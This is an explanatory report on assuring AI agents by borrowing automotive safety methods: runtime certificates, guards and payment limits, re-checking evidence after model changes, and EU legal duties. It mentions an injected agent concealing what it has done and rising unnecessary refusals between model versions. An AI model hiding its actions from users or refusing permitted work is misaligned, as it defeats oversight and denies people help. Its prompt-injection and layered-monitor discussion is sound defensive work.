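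Fixing the tools, data and users in advance removes much of what made the model attractive. A company that wants to offer 20 tools in any combination has to assess the combinations or forbid most of them. It could instead sell an email assistant and a payment assistant that never share a session, but they would also need separate memories and address books. Users who want a single assistant for everything will dislike this, and some will build their own from an open-weight model. The provider of such a model can declare a domain for it, which helps conscientious downloaders, but others can ignore it.

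A declared domain restores the fourth premise only if it excludes text from outsiders. That restriction is practical for an assistant that analyses a company's own sales figures, but it would remove most of the purpose of an assistant that reads email.

### Certificates that machines check during operation

Schneider and Trapp developed another remedy, conditional safety certificates or ConSerts, for machines that are first connected to each other after they are sold. According to Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts*, the certificates let these machines check whether, and in which configuration, they can cooperate safely. Schneider and colleagues illustrate the idea with a tractor and a round baler, which gathers cut crops into bales. The baler can control the tractor's speed and steering, but the two may come from different manufacturers. Existing products of this type worked only in pairs that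 the manufacturers had analysed together.

The baler's manufacturer begins with an ordinary hazard analysis of the tractor and baler together. The industry is assumed to have agreed that whoever supplies the controlling application is responsible for it. One hazard is that the stationary tractor starts moving by itself. The requirement to prevent this needs level d on the agricultural equivalent of the ASIL scale near houses, where people are often close by, but only level c in remote fields.

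The manufacturer next defines several levels of guarantee. In the example, the highest allows full automation anywhere, and the middle one allows it only in certain areas. The default, which the baler can always offer, allows very limited operation, without automatic steering or starting from a standstill.

Each of the other levels depends on conditions of two kinds. A demand is a safety requirement that another machine has to meet, for instance that the tractor controls its speed to level d. Runtime evidence is a fact that the machines can establish for themselves while in use, such as their position. The manufacturer connects these conditions with "and" and "or". A simplified rule for the middle level could be

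full automation in this field = (tractor meets level c) AND (position is away from houses)

Safety experts or an independent body then examine the manufacturer's argument and issue the certificate. All of this happens before the farmer buys anything.

When the farmer connects the machines, they exchange certificates that software can evaluate. Evaluation starts with the devices that depend on no others and ends with the baling application. Each device computes which guarantees it can offer and passes them on. The application compares these guarantees with its demands and finds the best level whose conditions are all met. The operator can then start baling at that level.

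An email assistant could have a certificate of the same kind. The levels below are invented.

| Level | What the assistant may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay up to €500 without asking | The payee is on a list that only the user can change, and the assistant has read no outside text in this session. |
| 2 | Prepare a payment for the user to confirm | The payment service itself shows the user the payee and the amount. |
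| 3 | Read and summarise email | None |

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a bill that arrived by email. The email connector reports that the session contains outside text, so the first level is unavailable. According to its certificate, the payment service shows the payee and amount, so the assistant can work at the second level. The system has checked the new combination without an engineer. But most bills arrive by email, so users would rarely get the automatic payments they may have wanted when they added the connector.

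Certificates therefore largely restore the second and third premises. Someone still has to analyse the combination in general terms, but nobody has to examine each pair of products. The uses must still be bounded. Schneider and colleagues note that a whole industry must agree on the types of service and the safety properties that can appear in certificates. This is realistic in agriculture because tractors do a limited number of things. An assistant that finds an unfamiliar type of tool would have to fall back to its lowest level.

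A machine can easily evaluate the conditions but may be unable to confirm that they hold. In the baler example, the lower requirement applies only if the position and the map are reliable, which the paper assumes. It leaves uncertainty and incomplete information during operation to later work, along with the links between safety and security. For the assistant, software can establish that an email came from outside the company, but it cannot rule out a hidden instruction in the email.

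Researchers have applied similar checks to AI agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) treats the agent as a component whose contracts state assumptions and guarantees about the order of its tool calls. During a run, a monitor reports whether each contract is idle, active or failed. For example, a refund request can create an obligation that the agent must meet before the run ends.

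*Soteria* gives each tool a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results, and adds rules about the whole sequence of calls. For the assistant, a precondition could limit each payment to €500. A sequence rule could require the user to confirm every payment made after the assistant has read outside text. This rule covers every tool that brings in outside text and every tool that makes payments, so the integrator does not need a separate rule for each pair. But it would miss the false address-book entry if the system kept no record between sessions that the entry came from an email.

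*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists five kinds of condition that a program can always decide:

- data stays within its permitted scope;
- the agent stays within its budget for money or computation;
- it does not use forbidden tools or destinations;
- each action fits the recorded state of the task;
- the log is complete enough for someone to run the steps again.

A program can check whether these conditions hold only after somebody has written the policy behind them. It can then confirm that an invoice is for less than €500 and that the payee is on the list, but it cannot establish from any record of tool calls whether the supplier delivered the goods.

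### Guards that assume little about the model

Bloomfield and Rushby believe that nobody currently understands AI components well enough to assure them directly. They would instead surround the components with guards, simpler systems that monitor the AI while it runs and intervene when necessary. Developers can build and verify some of these guards by conventional methods, so the overall system can have strong assurance even though engineers assume very little about the AI. They compare this with older methods for using off-the-shelf software in critical systems, including software without an ASIL in cars.

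For the assistant, the payment service could enforce a limit of €500 a day and accept only payees that the user has registered in person. The user then cannot lose more than €500 a day through the assistant, whatever the model does. Like the shop's limit on refunds, this limit depends on ordinary software and not on the model, so it holds even if someone has added 20 other tools or a prompt injection succeeds.

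Of the three remedies, only this one works well when the fourth premise fails, but it too makes the assistant less general. The assistant cannot pay a new plumber or a €2,000 bill. It can still make some mistakes within the limit, such as paying a €400 bill twice if it made the first payment late the day before.

Guards need a clear definition of an error. Bloomfield and Rushby list well-defined requirements as a condition for this approach, but many of an assistant's tasks lack them. For example, an attacker may want the assistant to omit an email about a deadline, which involves no payment or other action that a simple program could block. A guard against this would have to judge which emails matter, which requires a language model or something like it. Self-driving cars have the same difficulty, because a guard that prevents collisions must first recognise other vehicles.

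The paper allows such guards to use AI themselves, provided that simpler or different systems guard them in turn. The chain of guards should eventually end in something that engineers can assure by conventional means. For the summary, the last layer might be a plain list of every unread message, which ordinary software produces and the assistant cannot edit. The user could then spot the missing email, but checking the list would take some of the time that the summary was supposed to save.

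Several layers of protection can reduce the risk further, but their combined effect is hard to calculate. Anthropic uses probes on incoming content and, in some products, a classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing actions. In the coding tests on Fable 5.1, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, from 9.3% to 2.1%. But the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once fell by less than half, from 31 to 18. Repeated attempts therefore help an attacker more than the first pair of figures suggests. Gray Swan also used an attacker trained on earlier models without updating it, so one that adapted to the current model and its probes might have done better.

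Suppose the user also has to confirm each action and would notice nine out of ten bad ones. If the layers failed independently, 0.2% of attempts would succeed:

0.021 × 0.1 = 0.0021

But the competition showed that an injection can make an agent conceal what it has done. If the model writes the explanation that the user reads before confirming, an attack that defeats the model may also mislead the user, and the last layer then adds much less protection than calculated. The payment service, not the assistant, should therefore display the payee and the amount.

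For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby give recovery a larger role, because engineers often cannot specify every error in advance. The payment service could hold each payment to a new payee for 24 hours so that the user can cancel it. This would let the assistant pay the plumber after all. Recovery suits harms that are tolerable and reversible, and they exclude those too serious to allow even once. Recovery would not work for a forwarded message once the recipient has read it.

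Where a guard is placed matters most when nobody knows who the integrator is. A guard in the assistant's scaffold is lost if someone downloads the model and builds a different scaffold. A limit at the bank applies to any software that uses the customer's account, whichever model it uses, including an agent whose maker has never seen the model's safety manual. There is no equivalent place for a guard when the harm lies in what a downloaded model tells its user, since the text may never leave that person's computer.

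## What must be checked again after a change?

A payment limit set at the bank keeps working when someone replaces the model behind an assistant. Most safety evidence, however, applies to a particular version of a system, so engineers have to decide after each change how much of it is still valid. ISO 26262's procedure for this is called change management.

### From a change request to a new manual

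The rules for managing changes are in Part 8 of the standard. According to DIN's contents list, they cover planning, change requests and the analysis of each request. Eclipse S-CORE's *Concept Description* applies them to an open-source platform, where a change request is the only way to add a feature or alter the scope of an existing one. The contributor must list every affected work product (such as a specification, a test or a safety analysis), identify the effect on functional safety, and define the checks that will confirm the change. A manager with the right authority then accepts or rejects the request. If the change goes ahead, the project tracks it until there is convincing evidence that it was effective.

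Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Management Workflows* explains that the analysis covers the changed module or component, not a complete vehicle. Each integrator therefore has to work out what the change means for its own item. Before S-CORE releases a new version of the safety manual, the safety manager checks that all its entries are valid. The integrator can then compare the new manual with its own system, as it did with the first one.

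An element may need an impact analysis even if nobody has changed it. Synopsys' *Change Management with Impact Analysis During Safety-Critical IP and SoC Development* explains that ISO 26262 also requires one when a developer reuses an existing element, and that the developer must consider the new operating context. The engineering company Embitel says that a mismatch between an SEooC's assumptions and the real item also triggers an impact analysis.

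Safety standards generally require impact analysis without explaining in detail how to do it. In *Change Impact Analysis as required by safety standards, what to do?*, Myklebust, Stålhane and colleagues say this leaves companies new to the field "totally in the dark". They consider traceability the most important precondition, because without it the analysis becomes extremely difficult and costly. For *An Industrial Survey of Safety Evidence Change Impact Analysis Practice* (2016), de la Vara, Borg and colleagues surveyed 97 practitioners from 28 countries. The respondents had most often done the analysis entirely by hand, and their most frequent complaint was a lack of suitable tools.

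### How listed assumptions narrow the work

If a safety case records which assumptions each claim depends on, engineers can work out which claims a change might affect. Let D(c) be the set of assumptions behind claim c, and X the set of assumptions that the change touches. The engineers must re-examine the claims

{ c : D(c) ∩ X ≠ ∅ }

and can leave the others alone. If the maker of the steering lock switches to a different external watchdog, it has to re-examine the claim that the lock stays safe when the chip stops completely. It does not have to re-examine the claim that the chip notices when its two cores disagree.

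Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, in *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, describe how software could do part of this search. Each piece of evidence carries a manifest, which lists the inputs used to produce it and their versions:

m = {(a₁, v₁), …, (aₙ, vₙ)}

The evidence is out of date if any input aᵢ now has a later version than vᵢ. The search can also follow indirect links. For example, engineers may use a component's life test results to analyze how the component fails, and then use that analysis to calculate the risk for the whole system. A new life test would make both the analysis and the risk calculation suspect.

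The manifest identifies suspect evidence, but an expert still has to judge whether the claim is true, because an input may have changed only to correct a spelling mistake. The search also finds only links that someone has recorded. It would not have helped with Ariane 5 if the velocity limit had been missing from the manifest, as it was from the code.

The contract formula M ∩ E ⊆ M ∩ A ⊆ G ⊆ R distinguishes two kinds of change. When an integrator changes only the surroundings E, the supplier's evidence for M ∩ A ⊆ G remains valid, and the integrator has to show that the new surroundings are within A. When the supplier changes the component M, it has to produce that evidence again, which affects every integrator that relied on the old evidence.

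### When the provider replaces the model

An integrator can guard against unannounced changes by pinning the model, which means naming one exact version in every request. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. The promise does not cover the short aliases of some older models, which can move to a newer version. It also excludes the software around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic, which selects each word of the output. Anthropic warns that updates to this software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. A safety manual would have to list these parts as well, because a test result may depend on them.

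Google's promise is weaker. As of July 2026, it said that stable models "usually don't change", and its "latest" model names switch to each new release after two weeks' notice by email. Microsoft, which sells access to other companies' models, lets customers stay on one version, move when a new default version appears, or move when the current version expires.

Pinning a model version only postpones the change, because providers retire old models. The table compares Anthropic's *Model deprecations* with the policies of OpenAI, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

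| Company | Notice to customers | After the change or retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Requests fail |
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants; possibly only two weeks for previews | The standard service rejects requests |
| Google Cloud | Sets the date once the next stable version is out | Requests typically fail |
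| Microsoft | At least two weeks before a new version becomes the default | Requests fail or move to another version, depending on the customer's setting |

OpenAI may shorten its notice periods for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves a similar right. The usual periods are already short for anyone who has to rebuild a safety argument. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic told developers that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire 60 days later, on 22 January 2027, and recommended Opus 5.5 instead. Within those 60 days, an integrator would have to obtain evidence about the new model, adapt its prompts, repeat its own tests and have someone review the results.

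The old test configuration may not work with the new model. Anthropic's recent models reject requests that change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, so an integrator that set it to a fixed value for its tests cannot reproduce them. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models along with their base models. From 6 January 2027, its remaining fine-tuning customers can no longer start new training jobs on its self-service platform, so they may be unable to fine-tune the replacement in the same way.

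For a refund agent, a model that stops working is usually safer than one that is replaced automatically. Staff soon notice when refunds stop, but a replacement would keep issuing them even though the shop has never tested it. Microsoft tells customers who choose to move to each new default version that no action is required when the old one is retired. The service may keep running without any action, but the safety evidence must still be checked again. Nagvekar (2026) notes in *Model Upgrade and Migration Strategy for Microsoft Foundry* that Microsoft's documentation expects customers to evaluate and validate their applications before the deadline. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google announced automatic routing for some of its models on 1 December 2026, so its customers should also find out which model will answer their requests.

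### How much behaviour shifts between versions

Researchers have measured such shifts since 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They found large changes on several tasks, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). That paper also describes a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. OpenAI can point that name at updated versions, so an integrator that used it had not pinned the model to one version.

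An integrator can't assume that a newer model will be either more or less cautious than its predecessor. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compares eight releases of models that accept both images and text. The newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, while the newer Qwen model refused more often.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial of programming tasks on several Claude models. Database and login functions stayed stable, but tasks that required structured data changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python in one task, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra data. Such changes could disable a safeguard even though they are unrelated to harmful requests. If the shop's software looks for the refund amount in a particular field and the new model puts it elsewhere, the check may fail to find it.

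Two studies suggest that a model's behaviour can change even when its version stays the same, but the evidence is weak. In *Test Before You Deploy*, a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single failure is little evidence of a change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment with a pinned version of GPT-4o. The experiment's main measure averaged 1.176 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June.

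The paper calls a silent model update the only plausible explanation. However, Anthropic's account of its own service shows that the surrounding software can change behaviour while the weights stay fixed. The eight exact zeros could also mean that the experiment's program had stopped reading the replies correctly. The cause may matter less to an integrator than the result, because evidence from May would have been misleading in June. After OpenAI retires this version on 14 January 2027, outsiders will find it hard to determine the cause.

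*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within a family of models than between families. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, unnecessary refusals on a test of toxic language rose from 6.6% to 8.6%, and harmful compliance stayed below 0.12%. An integrator replacing a model may therefore expect refusal behaviour to change less if the new model is from the same family. But that rise still means about 30% more unnecessary refusals, which could matter a great deal to a company whose customers cannot get an answer.

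### When the integrator makes the change

When an integrator changes a prompt, tool or permission, the model stays the same, but the assumptions behind the provider's guarantees may no longer hold. A dependency table can help the integrator identify which ones. The table below is an invented example for the shop's refund agent after the shop gives it a second tool, which issues gift cards worth up to €50. "Yes" means the claim depends on the assumption in that column.

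| Claim | Model version as tested | Instructions as tested | Refund tool's settings | Set of tools (changed) | Monthly review | Tests triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model calls the refund tool in at most 0.1% of conversations about forbidden refunds. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Repeat the test conversations with the gift card tool present. |
| No order costs the shop more than €100 without an employee's approval. | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Request a €100 refund and a gift card for the same order. |
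| Refunds go only to the card that paid for the order. | No | No | Yes | No | No | None |
| The review detects a rise in wrong refunds to 1% in about 99% of months. | No | No | No | No | Yes | None |

The first claim takes the most work to recheck. Merely showing a model some tools can change what it refuses, so the shop cannot assume the old rate still applies. If the provider has not tested this combination of tools, the shop may have to repeat all 12,000 conversations itself.

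The second claim takes only a few minutes to test, and it fails. The refund tool still enforces its limit of €100, but a customer could also receive a €50 gift card, so one order could cost the shop €150. The shop could fix this with a single limit that covers both tools. That would change the refund tool's settings, so the shop would have to test the third claim as well.

Other changes affect different columns. If the shop extends its return period from 30 to 60 days, it has to change the instructions, correct the expected answers because some forbidden refunds are now allowed, and repeat the tests for the first claim. If the provider retires the model, only the first claim needs new evidence, because ordinary software enforces the second and third claims and they still hold for the new model. An integrator that puts its most important limits in ordinary software therefore has less to redo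 within a 60-day notice period.

The claim about the monthly review in the last row remains true, because the reviewers count only wrong calls to the refund tool. But it can mislead the shop, because nobody is counting wrong gift cards. The table doesn't show this gap because it contains no claim about gift cards. Before using the table, the shop has to do a fresh hazard analysis of the new tool to find what new harm the change makes possible.

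### Safety cases that software can update

A real safety case may have hundreds of claims, and AI systems can change every week. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes recording each claim in a form that software can read. Each record has six fields: the property, a description, the metric, the measured value, the evidence and the conditions under which the claim applies. The evidence field contains a digital fingerprint of the tested file, so software can detect changes to the file. The records form a graph that shows which claims depend on which others. After a change, software rechecks only the claims that depend on the altered component and blocks the release if the system no longer meets the safety policy.

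Some rules calculate a new value instead of requiring a new test. In Zhao's example, a chatbot draws on 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and its owner adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The accuracy of the combined collection is

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is correct for the collection, but users may ask about the new documents more often than the old ones. If half of their questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents they rely on is only 87.5%. Someone has to check that such a rule fits the claim it updates, because the software will apply the rule even if it doesn't fit.

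In the same example, monitoring after release finds that the chatbot's rate of factual errors has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires a rate below 3%, so the software alerts an engineer. It also restores the previous version, because the rate has passed a second threshold of 4%. Zhao built a prototype, but these figures are illustrations, not measurements. Zhao accepts that some judgements, such as an ethical review, need an expert's signature.

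The method would work less well for models that the integrator uses through a provider's service. The integrator cannot take a fingerprint of weights it does not have, so it would have to record the model's ID instead. That ID would stay the same if the provider changed its safety classifiers.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, also worry about model updates that the system's owner does not control. They propose three connected tools: a builder that updates the safety case after each round of tests, a validator that helps government bodies or accredited reviewers check it, and a registry that stores the approved versions. They illustrate their approach with an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. The registry could let a regulator trace how a safety case changed between versions, but it would not make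 the underlying tests more reliable.

### Is impact analysis sound for a model?

An impact analysis is sound if it marks for rechecking every claim that the change has made false. Engineers who change ordinary software can trace which other parts use the changed code, although they may miss some links. A foundation model has no separate modules to trace, and even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken its refusals. If a provider retrains a model to improve its French, nobody can establish by inspection that its English-language refund decisions are unaffected.

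The safe rule is to treat the exact weights as an assumption behind every claim about the model's behaviour. All of those claims must then be checked again after any retraining, however small. This keeps the analysis sound for the listed claims, but it doesn't reduce the work of rechecking the model. Listing assumptions therefore reduces rechecking mainly when the change is outside the model.

Testing has to do what tracing cannot. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests, which allows comparison with earlier versions, and on a fresh set that differs from it. It measures drift as the probability that two successive versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

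D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x))

Here x is a request, and g is the type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. A high value is not necessarily bad, because the new version may have corrected old mistakes. The measure misses changes in the content of an answer, so *RADE* recommends scoring correctness separately.

Suppose the shop replays 3,000 independent, representative requests with a new model and every outcome stays the same. By the rule of 3/n, up to 0.1% of outcomes could still have changed. That could raise the rate of forbidden refunds from the 0.05% in the provider's tests to 0.15%, above the guaranteed limit. The comparison could therefore reveal a large change but could not confirm that the guarantee still holds.

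Some outcomes will differ even if the model is the same. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou repeated questions to the same version, its answers differed in 2.8% of cases in one comparison and 7.0% in another. At the lower rate, 3,000 requests would produce about 84 differences without any update. The shop would first have to run the old model twice to measure how often its answers differ, which it can do only while the old model is still available.

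An integrator that runs a downloaded model can avoid forced updates by keeping the old weights. But Myklebust and colleagues point out that not updating also carries risks. An integrator that keeps an old model to preserve its evidence may also keep weaknesses that a newer version has largely fixed. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, resisted known prompt injections much better than Fable 5 did.

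## Who is legally responsible for the assumptions?

The contract and the law determine whether a provider owed anything more to an integrator that has to replace a model within 60 days, or that never received a failure rate for it. Companies in the car industry often settle this question before development starts.

### Supplier agreements in the car industry

If a carmaker orders a part to its own specification, ISO 26262 requires the two companies to draw up a development interface agreement, which divides the safety work between them. According to Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, the agreement must name a safety manager at each company and record which activities each company will carry out and who is responsible for each activity. It must also list the documents they will exchange and the safety targets, such as ASILs, that the part must meet. In the standard's example, the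 supplier provides a hardware component with ASIL C, and a table lists the data that each side sends the other. The standard does not prescribe how the companies divide the technical work.

The supplier of an SEooC starts without an interface agreement because it has no customer to sign one. It chooses its own safety targets, and the safety manual takes the agreement's place. The supplier writes this manual alone, whereas a customer can negotiate an interface agreement. Interface agreements can still be relevant to an SEooC, and Semiconductor Engineering describes them in connection with SEooC chip designs whose development may be spread around the world.

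An integrator that chooses an SEooC takes on work it could otherwise have assigned by contract. If STMicroelectronics had developed the SPC570S to order for a steering lock, the lock's maker could have specified how quickly the chip must report a fault. With the generic chip, the maker has to check the assumed time limit itself and pay for any change.

An integrator does not break the law merely by skipping this check. But according to material from the conference organiser IQPC, technical standards and legal rules together form the basis for evaluating safety-related systems. A court deciding whether a carmaker took enough care could therefore ask whether the carmaker had checked the assumptions in the manual.

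### What every integrator of a model should receive

The EU's AI Act contains the nearest legal equivalents. Under the Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model is a "provider", and so is one that develops an AI system. An integrator that builds a model into its own system is a "downstream provider".

Under *Article 53*, a model's provider must give integrators information that enables "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and helps them meet their own legal duties. According to the business federation FEDIL, the rules for general-purpose models apply from 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

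The minimum contents set out in the European Commission's *Annex XII* include the model's intended tasks, the types of system it can go into, its usage policy, its licence, the formats of its inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to integrate it. The provider must also describe the type and origin of the data used for training and testing. The list does not include error rates, known failures or the conditions under which a test result holds. An integrator could argue that it needs this information to understand the model's limitations, but it would have to rely on the general wording of Article 53.

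Providers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show compliance. Under the Code's *Transparency Chapter*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories must keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market. They must also answer an integrator's request for further information if the integrator needs it to understand the model or comply with the Act. They normally have 14 days to reply, and may protect trade secrets. The online shop could ask this way how often a model issues forbidden refunds. If it had 60 days' notice to replace a retired model, the wait for an answer might take up almost a quarter of that time.

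The Code includes a *Model Documentation Form* that marks who receives each piece of information. The table compares the form and Annex XII with the contents of a safety manual.

| Content of a safety manual | Nearest item in Annex XII or the form | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed requirements | Intended or restricted uses; suitable or unsuitable types of system | Integrators, and authorities on request |
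| Guarantees with failure rates | None | No one |
| Assumptions of use | Usage policy; tools, software and hardware needed for integration | Integrators; authorities can request the policy |
| Known failures | None | No one |
| Test evidence | Type and origin of test data, without results | Integrators, and authorities on request |
| Reasons and assumptions behind the design | General description | Authorities only, on request |

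The last row is almost the reverse of automotive practice, where the supplier records its assumptions mainly for the integrator. The form's design assumptions are not quite assumptions of use, because they concern how the provider built and trained the model. But they might show, for example, that the provider had only certain languages or users in mind. The form is also short. It recommends 200 words on intended uses and 100 on the technical means of integration, whereas the SPC570S manual is 61 pages long.

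Signatories promise to control the quality of this documentation themselves, and nobody outside the company has to check it before an integrator relies on it. At the higher ASILs, by contrast, an independent assessor judges the supplier's safety work. The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, according to a European Union regulation on these evaluations. But it acts as a supervisor, and a shop cannot order an evaluation of its own refund agent.

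Many open-weight models come with even less documentation. Providers of free and open-source models that meet certain conditions do not have to supply this documentation, unless the model is powerful enough for the Act to class it as carrying systemic risk.

### Written agreements for high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or as safety components of certain products. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act.

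This rule is the closest thing in the Act to the development interface agreement. It lets the parties decide what information is necessary, so a company that sells software for ranking job applicants could demand error rates for each group of applicants. The shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, in which case the shop could not use the rule.

Suppliers of free and open-source tools and components do not need such an agreement. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages them to publish model cards and data sheets instead. This exception does not cover general-purpose models, so the provider of an open-weight model might need an agreement with a company it has never heard of.

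*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened these duties but postponed them. It explicitly added AI models to the things a supplier might provide, and it made breaches punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. But Article 25 will apply only from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. In December 2026, an integrator can therefore invoke a model provider's duties under Article 53 but cannot yet insist on an agreement under Article 25.

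The rule in Article 25 will not apply directly to AI in cars, because the Act places road vehicles in a group of products to which only a few of its articles apply. The laws for those products should eventually adopt requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15, but those articles do not cover agreements with suppliers. Carmakers will therefore still depend on ISO 26262 and their own contracts.

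It is also unclear how some companies could comply. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, considers a written agreement infeasible for web services that an agent calls only at runtime. The service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it. Even for a fixed product, an integrator that bought a finished assistant from one company may have no contract with the company that made the underlying model.

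Schnurr proposes passing information along the chain of existing contracts. Each integrator would get what it needs from its direct suppliers, which would get it from theirs. This requires fewer agreements, but each company that alters the model would have to identify which version an error rate applies to and add its own test results.

The proposal also lists what suppliers might share, such as a model's average performance, how this varies between uses, what can make it worse and how the supplier measured it. An agreement that included all of this would contain much of what goes into a safety manual, but the list is only a suggestion. The AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising such models, may publish voluntary contract terms, and CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported that it was still developing guidelines on these responsibilities.

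### When an integrator becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a company takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on an existing high-risk AI system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, an employer could take on these duties by repurposing a general office assistant to rank job applicants.

The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. Since the Omnibus, this help has explicitly included technical documentation, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes", which is close to the list of known failures in a safety manual. But the original provider has no duty to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. In that case, the employer would still have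 its new legal duties but no right to the original provider's help in meeting them.

An exclusion in a safety manual can look similar, but it marks a use for which the provider has no evidence. A provider that excludes every high-risk use may have no such technical reason. Schnurr would also let suppliers of models and other components exclude high-risk uses, unless they market their products for those uses or knowingly accept a particular use. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in how far such duties extend, supported or contributed input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, but Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions.

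Different rules determine when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that fine-tuning a model does not automatically make someone its provider. The Commission's guidelines use a rough threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. Training on a few thousand customer conversations would be far below that.

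According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the guidelines identify who must ensure that smaller modifications comply, which could leave nobody updating the documentation. Fine-tuning can invalidate a provider's guarantee even when it is much too small to make anyone responsible for a new one. This gap matters less in a high-risk system, because the system's provider is responsible for the whole product.

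### Who compensates an injured person?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It extends to AI and other software, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while earlier products remain under the old rules.

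Some EU countries may miss the deadline. In June 2026, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that only about a third of member states had published draft bills. Because a directive binds governments, people normally cannot rely on it directly in a lawsuit against a private company. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline may therefore have to sue under existing national law, though courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as possible.

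The directive also treats the maker of a component as a manufacturer. If a faulty component makes a product defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either the product's maker or the component's. Components include software and some digital services built into a product, so a foundation model that runs in a provider's data centre might qualify, though courts have yet to decide this.

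Suppose a car's voice control relies on a language model, the model refuses a command to stop, and a passenger is hurt. The passenger could sue both the carmaker and the model's provider. The provider has a defence if the defect is due to the car's design or to the carmaker's instructions. If the provider had told integrators in its safety manual to handle the word "stop" with separate software and the carmaker did not do so, the manual would be written evidence for that defence. If the carmaker met every assumption, it could use the same manual to help show that the fault was in the model, but it would still have to compensate the passenger.

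A provider could not protect itself by assuming that an obvious danger will not arise. Assuming that drivers never mumble, for example, would be a poor defence, because courts have to consider both a product's instructions and how people can reasonably be expected to use it.

Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* describes presumptions that a product was defective or caused the damage, which the manufacturer can try to rebut, and new rules on access to evidence. Under these rules, an injured person might obtain test results in court that the integrator never received from the provider.

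Companies cannot use a contract to reduce an injured person's rights under the directive, but they can agree on which of them ultimately pays. According to the guide *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, an integrator can agree in advance not to recover its costs from a small or very small maker of a software component. The leading model providers are much too large to benefit from this rule.

The directive covers injuries and damage to private property or data, but not ordinary business losses. If the refund agent gives away €5,000, the shop has to rely on its contract to recover the money.

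### Contract terms and court decisions

Existing contracts give the shop little recourse. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which provides the model "as is" and makes users solely responsible for deciding whether it is appropriate for their purpose. An integrator that tests the model carefully has no stronger claim under this licence than one that does not test it.

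Paying customers may have a claim, but a limited one. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 capped each side's liability, with some exceptions, at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. If the shop paid €400 a month, the cap would be

12 × €400 = €4,800

In the earlier example of forged approvals, wrong refunds could cost up to €7,800 in a month. The shop would also have to show that the provider had broken a promise, which is difficult when the contract specifies no error rate.

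Courts have so far given little guidance on written assumptions in cases about AI products. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for all the information on its website. The tribunal did not address what the airline could recover from a software supplier.

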